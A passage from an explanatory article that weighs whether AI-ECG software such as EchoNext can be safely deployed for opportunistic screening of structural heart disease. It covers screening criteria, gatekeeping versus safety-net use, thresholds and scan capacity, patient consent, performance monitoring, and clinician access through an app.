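- Did the test patients come from the hospital that supplied the training data, and had their doctors already ordered an echocardiogram?
- If the tool did better than doctors, what information did the doctors have, and is it a task they normally do?
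- Did the regulator clear the tool or approve it, and for what use?
- Has a randomised trial shown that patients live longer or feel better when doctors see the result?
- Who is making the claim, and do they earn money if hospitals use the tool?

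## Under what conditions would opportunistic screening be safe to deploy?

In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles of screening by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner, and health services still use them. The condition screened for should be an important health problem with a recognisable early stage and an accepted treatment. There should be a suitable test that people are willing to have, facilities for diagnosis and treatment, and an agreed policy on whom to treat. The tenth principle, which HealthKnowledge quotes, is that finding cases should be "a continuing process and not a 'once and for all' project".

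The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, has a longer and stricter list. Its *Criteria for a population screening programme* has 20 items. One is that high-quality randomised trials have shown that the programme reduces deaths or illness. Another is that enough staff and facilities are in place before the programme starts.

Both lists are mainly about organised programmes, but opportunistic screening probably needs just as much evidence. The patient has already had the ECG and running the software costs little, but most of the harm and expense comes from the echocardiograms and diagnoses that follow. These are the same whether the patient answered a screening invitation or came in for a knee operation. AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, from a Canadian public-health textbook, says doctors should look for cases among their own patients only when the expected benefits outweigh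 the risks.

### Which conditions meet the criteria?

The table rates the conditions EchoNext screens for against four of the criteria. The ratings are judgements based on the clearance study and the treatment trials.

| Condition | Accurate test | Agreed treatment policy | Earlier treatment helps | Trials of AI-ECG screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left ventricle | Fair | Yes, at 40% or below | Yes | More diagnoses, benefit unknown |
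| Severe aortic stenosis | Uncertain | Yes | Fewer hospital admissions | None completed |
| Moderate aortic stenosis | Poor | Repeat scans | No clear benefit | None completed |
| Valve regurgitation | Modest | Depends on the valve and severity | Mostly observational evidence | None completed |
| Severe left ventricular hypertrophy | Poor | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | None completed |
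| Pulmonary hypertension | Modest | Depends on the cause | Depends on the cause | None completed |

A weak left ventricle comes closest to meeting the criteria. Chen and colleagues rank screening for a low ejection fraction among the most advanced uses of AI-ECG, while valve disease is still at the validation stage. A cautious hospital could therefore begin with software that detects only a weak ventricle. A general flag for structural heart disease also covers the other conditions, including those for which nobody knows whether early diagnosis helps.

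None of the heart conditions meets the criterion on randomised trials. The UK National Screening Committee accepts in its *Evidence review criteria* that such trials may be impractical or unethical in some high-risk groups, but expects them wherever they are feasible. Trials are clearly feasible for AI-ECG, since several are under way.

### Adding scans and taking scans away

Otabor and colleagues explain that EchoNext's developers distinguish two uses of the software. It can serve as a safety net, prompting an echocardiogram for someone who would not otherwise have had one, or as a gatekeeper, helping decide whether a patient gets an echocardiogram.

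If a safety net misses a patient's valve disease, the patient is usually no worse off than without the software, but if a gatekeeper misses it, the patient loses a scan that would have found it. A gatekeeper therefore needs a low threshold so that it misses very little, while a safety net needs a higher one to limit false alarms.

Two studies tested models as gatekeepers for echocardiography, using old records of patients who had all received an echocardiogram. In *Prediction of normal echocardiograms from 12-lead electrocardiograms using deep learning*, Arends, Ahmetagic and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80,635 ECGs from two Dutch hospitals, set its threshold for 95% sensitivity, and then tested it on outpatients. In *AI-augmented ECG for pre-echocardiography triage*, Kumara Swamy, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on ECG images from Bengaluru, India, and tested it at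 a hospital in Kolkata that belongs to the same company. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a hospital used EchoNext this way, based on its clearance study. The last three rows are calculated from the published results.

| | Dutch model | Indian model, Kolkata | EchoNext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the target disease | 20.3% | 16.4% | 34.8% |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 82% | 74% |
| Specificity | 35% | 73% | 75% |
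| Would skip a scan, per 1,000 | 281 | 640 | 582 |
| Have the disease but skip a scan, per 1,000 | 10 | 29 | 92 |
| Unnecessary scans avoided per missed case | 27 | 21 | 5 |

EchoNext would be a poor gatekeeper at its cleared threshold, and the FDA did not clear it for ruling out disease.

The Dutch model did much better. Arends and colleagues report that it missed 41 cases, or 1.0% of all 4,024 patients, but the more relevant rate is 3.6%, because only 1,130 patients would have skipped a scan. None of the 41 had severe disease, which is reassuring, but with 1,130 patients the true rate of severe disease among those who skip a scan could still be as high as about 1 in 380. The model's target conditions also omit thickened walls and fluid around the heart, so some patients counted as safe to skip may have needed their scan.

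The Indian model would avoid more scans but miss more disease. According to Kumara Swamy and colleagues, 95% of the missed cases were mild to moderate valve disease or borderline reductions in ejection fraction. But they counted an ejection fraction as low only at 35% or below. A patient at 38%, who could benefit from heart-failure drugs, would count as correctly skipping the scan unless the echocardiogram showed something else wrong.

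The results in Bengaluru were less reassuring for older people and for valve disease. Of the patients over 65 who would have skipped a scan based on the model's result, 8% had one of the target conditions. Sensitivity was 94% for a low ejection fraction but only 72% for aortic stenosis. When the researchers excluded patients with a low ejection fraction, overall sensitivity fell from 80% to 71%, although they describe performance as stable. They write that the model is not a standalone rule-out test, yet conclude that it can identify patients who can safely defer imaging. The results do not support that conclusion for older patients.

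Gatekeeping could be justified where scans are scarce. If the Dutch clinics gave the 1,130 freed appointments to other patients with the same 20.3% rate of disease, those scans would find about 229 cases, compared with the 41 missed by gatekeeping. But this is a gain only if those patients would otherwise have gone without a scan. Putting low-scoring patients at the back of the queue would achieve much of the same benefit without denying anyone a scan.

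A hospital should want stronger evidence before it cancels scans. To show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 people who skip a scan have severe disease, researchers would have to scan about 3,000 low-scoring patients anyway and find no severe cases. At the Dutch rate, they would need about 10,700 referred patients to get 3,000 with low scores. A randomised trial would then need to show that patients who skip the scan do no worse. The conditions below apply only to using the screening as a safety net.

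### Deciding whom to check

The hospital first has to define who is eligible. It should exclude people with known structural heart disease, because they already need follow-up, and people who have had a recent echocardiogram. VALVE-AI, the Taiwanese trial for valve disease, excludes anyone scanned in the previous three years. People with a murmur or unexplained breathlessness should go straight to an echocardiogram. A minimum age would raise the positive predictive value (PPV).

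The FDA did not clear EchoNext for patients with pacemakers, which produce their own electrical signal and change the shape of the QRS complex. Evidence on how much pacemakers affect accuracy is mixed. Abbaoui and colleagues report that the *rECHOmmend* model was less accurate in people with pacemakers or existing heart failure, while Kumara Swamy and colleagues found the same sensitivity in Kolkata whether or not pacemaker patients were included. Until there is better evidence, a hospital should follow the terms of the clearance.

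The rules also need to cover repeat ECGs. A person with a false flag this year will probably get another next year, because whatever caused it is still there. After a normal echocardiogram, the hospital should suppress further flags for a few years unless the patient develops symptoms.

### Running the software silently first

Before anyone acts on a flag, the hospital should run the software in the background for several months to check whether it can read the local ECG files and how many people it flags. The UK National Screening Committee's criteria similarly require that the distribution of test values in the target population be known before anyone sets a cut-off.

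At its cleared specificity of 75.2%, EchoNext would flag about a quarter of people even if none of them had structural heart disease. But it flagged only 9% of patients who had never had an echocardiogram in its developers' silent run. Either the developers used a stricter threshold or those patients had far fewer abnormal ECGs than the patients in the clearance study. A hospital that planned clinic capacity around the 9% rate could receive three times as many flags as it expected.

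Echocardiograms that doctors order anyway will provide some information about accuracy, but the patients who get them are not typical. A better check is to invite a random sample of flagged and unflagged people for an echocardiogram, with their consent. If 3.7% of unflagged people have structural heart disease, as in the example below, scanning 300 of them would find about 11 cases, and the hospital could conclude that the true rate was between about 2% and 6.5%. If the software reports probabilities, the hospital can use these results to recalibrate them.

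### Matching the threshold to the number of scans

If 20,000 people a year are eligible at a hospital and 10% of them, or 2,000, have undiagnosed structural heart disease, EchoNext at its cleared threshold would flag 1,474 people with the disease and miss 526. It would also flag 4,464 people without the disease, so a quarter of the 5,938 flags would be correct. Scanning everyone flagged, at 45 minutes each, would take about 4,450 hours, or the working year of two to three sonographers.

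Now suppose the hospital has room for only 1,000 extra scans a year. The table compares four ways to use them. The last row assumes, as in earlier estimates, that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

| Plan | People checked | Flags | Scans | Cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose people at random, without software | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Keep the threshold and scan some of the flagged people at random | 20,000 | 5,938 | 1,000 | 248 |
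| Keep the threshold but check only people from a group with 20% prevalence | 2,900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 426 |
| Raise the threshold until it produces 1,000 flags | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 531 |

The second plan is what a hospital would end up with if it switched the software on without planning. It would leave 4,938 people with a flag in their records and no scan, and about 1,200 of them would have structural heart disease. If one of them later died of it, the hospital would have to explain why it had screened for the disease but not acted on the result.

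Raising the threshold finds the most disease with the available scans, and just over half of the people flagged would have it. But sensitivity falls to 27%, so the programme would miss almost three quarters of cases. The highest-scoring people would probably include many with a weak ventricle and relatively few with aortic stenosis, because the software detects a weak ventricle more easily.

A hospital using EchoNext may not be able to choose this plan. According to the FDA, the cleared model is locked and gives only yes-or-no results, so staff can't change the threshold or rank the flagged patients. The developer would have to supply a version with a stricter threshold, which might need a new clearance. In the meantime, the hospital could check fewer people, choosing them by age or from their health records, as in the TARGET-AI project described in *An artificial intelligence model demonstrates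 the potential for improving the efficiency* (Xi, 2026). A brief handheld scan could also remove some false flags before the full echocardiogram.

Many patients flagged in the randomised trials of screening for a low ejection fraction never had an echocardiogram. Ahmed and colleagues conclude from these trials that screening did not substantially increase referrals, but a programme that promises a scan to everyone it flags can't rely on that finding to show that echocardiography departments will cope.

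The hospital also has to decide where flagged people go in the queue for scans. In the example, 25% of them have structural heart disease. Among patients whose doctors had ordered scans, the figure was 20% for the Dutch outpatients and 35% for the patients in EchoNext's clearance study. A flag alone is therefore not a reason to put someone without symptoms ahead of a breathless patient. The hospital should add capacity for the extra scans, or symptomatic patients will wait longer.

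Pressure to lower the threshold is likely after the first well-publicised missed case, and under the UK National Screening Committee's criteria, planners should anticipate it. In this hospital, raising sensitivity from 74% to 90% would find about 330 more cases but increase flags from 5,938 to about 10,600.

### Who is responsible for a flag?

An alert sent to a shared inbox can easily be missed because no one is responsible for it. The doctor who ordered the ECG may be an anaesthetist or emergency physician who won't see the patient again. Each alert therefore needs a named person to contact the patient, order the scan and record the result. A coordinator could take over any alert still open after a fixed period, such as 30 days.

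Stamford Health in Connecticut has a similar arrangement for chest CT scans. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Detect Heart Disease Faster* (Hodson, 2026) reports that software there looks for calcium in the aortic valve on scans taken for other reasons. It notifies the doctor who ordered the scan and recommends a cardiology referral. Among roughly 300 patients, the team found 11 with severe calcification and stenosis confirmed by echocardiogram. The report does not give the number of patients referred unnecessarily.

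The right person to act on an alert may differ between settings. In the Mayo Clinic's primary-care trial, alerts directed echocardiograms towards flagged patients, while on the Taiwanese wards they mainly led to more cardiology consultations, according to the 2026 review *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*. A general practice could make the patient's own doctor responsible, but a hospital might do better to send ward alerts to a cardiology team.

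### Telling patients about a result they didn't ask for

Someone who has an ECG before a knee operation has agreed to a check of their heart's electrical activity, but not necessarily to a search for valve disease. The UK National Screening Committee expects people to receive evidence-based information, including on the possible consequences of further tests and treatment, to help them make an informed choice.

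Running screening software on thousands of ECGs is a deliberate search for disease, unlike an incidental finding that a doctor happens to notice, and most of the people it flags will be healthy. Some doctors might still argue that the software is only a better way to read an ECG, and that nobody asks permission before looking for a known sign of a thickened ventricle.

A workable compromise is to tell patients before the ECG that software will check for structural heart disease, and let them opt out. Flagged patients should then have a proper conversation with staff before deciding on a scan. In the example hospital, staff could explain that about one in four flagged patients has structural heart disease, that some of those who have it will need only monitoring, and that a scan may also find something harmless. Unflagged patients should know that the check doesn't rule out heart disease.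 About 1 in 27 of them would have it, so they should still report breathlessness, chest pain or fainting.

### Providing scans and treatment in time

Under the UK National Screening Committee's criteria, care for people already diagnosed should be as good as possible before screening begins. Care for valve disease may not meet this standard in many places. In the European Society of Cardiology's account of its 2025 guidelines, Fabien Praz, one of the task force's chairs, says valve disease "continues to be underdiagnosed and undertreated". If a hospital has patients with known severe stenosis who never see a specialist, following them up would need no new software and would probably do more good than looking for new cases.

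The hospital should also set maximum waiting times for the scan, for a cardiology appointment after an abnormal scan, and for treatment. A long wait for a scan reduces the benefit of early detection and prolongs worry for the three quarters of flagged people who have no structural heart disease.

### Monitoring missed cases, drift and unequal follow-up

A screening programme learns about missed cases only if it looks for them. It can check new diagnoses of structural heart disease against old ECG results, or scan a small random sample of unflagged people each year.

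The software's performance can also drift when the hospital buys new ECG machines, updates their filters or starts to see different patients. The flag rate is easy to track, and a sudden change in it is an early warning. The example hospital would check about 400 people a week and flag about 30% of them. By chance alone, the weekly rate would fall outside 23% to 37% only about once in seven years, so a rate outside that range is a reason to investigate. But a stable flag rate doesn't prove that the software is still accurate, because false alarms could replace true ones.

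Even if the software is equally accurate in two groups of patients, the programme will find fewer cases in the group where fewer flagged people have the follow-up scan. Suppose the software detects 74% of cases in both groups, but 80% of flagged people in one group have the scan and only 40% in the other. The programme then finds 59% of cases in the first group and 30% in the second. Antoniades and Chan warn that cost may restrict follow-up in privately funded health systems. A hospital should therefore check whether the proportion of flagged people who complete a scan and start treatment differs by age, sex, ethnicity, language or insurance.

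### Deciding in advance when to stop

People who have invested in a programme may find reasons to continue it, so the hospital should write its stopping rules before the programme begins. It could stop issuing new flags if symptomatic patients start to wait longer for echocardiograms, or if the open flags exceed the number of scans available in the next two months. It could also set a minimum yield. For example, it could pause to investigate if the first 100 scans find 15 cases or fewer, which would happen only about 1% of the time if a quarter of flagged people had structural heart disease.

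A hospital should also reconsider the programme if a large randomised trial elsewhere finds that acting on flags does not reduce hospital admissions or deaths, even if its own software is working as expected.

### Access through a clinician's app

Doctors can already use EchoNext without any of this preparation. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, they can submit an ECG on OpenEvidence, a free AI platform, and receive a prediction. Their hospital or practice need not have agreed to anything, set aside scans or made anyone responsible for follow-up.

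In TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*, Travis Zack, the platform's chief medical officer, argues that AI could widen disparities if large academic hospitals can afford it but community practices, which are the most overwhelmed by patients, cannot. Hospital purchasing can take years, and he thinks patients should not have to wait for it.

This is a strong argument, particularly for a rural doctor who has an ECG machine but no cardiologist nearby. The app also avoids some problems of mass screening. A doctor who chooses to submit an ECG has probably already wondered about the patient's heart, so disease is likely to be more common in these patients than in all patients who have an ECG. The same doctor receives the result and can act on it.

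However, a doctor who is unsure whether to refer a patient may use the app to decide. Suppose the doctor estimates a 20% chance of structural heart disease. At the accuracy in the clearance study, a flag would raise it to about 43%, and a negative result would lower it to about 8%. An 8% chance is too high to justify cancelling a scan for a patient with suspicious symptoms, but a busy doctor might well cancel it. The FDA summary warns against this use, and the app can display the same warning, but nobody in the patient's hospital would know how often doctors ignored it.

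Scattered use is also hard to monitor. Doctors choose which ECGs to submit, and the platform may never receive the echocardiogram results. Departments that had no part in the decision have to do the extra scans. If 500,000 doctors each submitted one ECG a month and the software flagged 30% of them, it would produce about 1.8 million flags a year.

The app could be safer and still keep most of its advantages. Before showing a result, it could ask whether the patient has a pacemaker, known disease or a recent scan, and who will arrange an echocardiogram if the result is positive. It could later ask the doctor what the scan showed, and publish the totals. Another way to reach small practices is to add AI results to the software a clinic uses to manage its ECGs. *HeartSciences Launches New Version of MyoVista Insights with AI-ECG* (Hodson, 2026) describes a system that does this with another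 company's low-ejection-fraction model. The result appears alongside the ECG, which makes it easier to audit, but the clinic still has to organise the follow-up.

### What screening bodies and cardiology societies have said

No major screening body or cardiology society appears to have recommended routine AI-ECG screening for structural heart disease. The UK National Screening Committee's *What evidence supports the UK NSC to recommend screning* (2026) does not discuss AI-ECG, but its general position is that a promising test is not enough on its own, and that introducing screening outside the national process risks inconsistency, avoidable harm and a loss of public trust. The committee invited proposals for new screening topics from July to September 2026.

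The American Heart Association's first scientific statement on AI, published in 2024, concluded that few AI tools had been proven to improve care, according to DAIC's *Urgent Need to Develop Best Practices to Advance Use of AI* (2024). *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (Jain, Goto and colleagues, 2025), the association's science advisory of that December, warns that new tools are arriving faster than good clinical evidence. It calls for evaluation and monitoring in proportion to risk, so software that adds a scan would need less scrutiny than software that cancels one.

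Svennberg, Han and colleagues, writing for European and American heart-rhythm societies in *State of the art of artificial intelligence in clinical electrophysiology in 2025*, note that their field lacks a standard way to report AI research. Their statement is about rhythm disorders, but inconsistent reporting also makes AI-ECG models for structural disease hard to compare.

The 2025 European guidelines on valve disease strengthen the case for early diagnosis but don't endorse AI-ECG as the way to achieve it. *Key updates in valvular heart disease management* (Sticchi, 2025) explains that the guidelines move treatment to an earlier stage of disease. If doctors treat more people before symptoms begin, they can't rely on symptoms such as breathlessness alone to identify patients.
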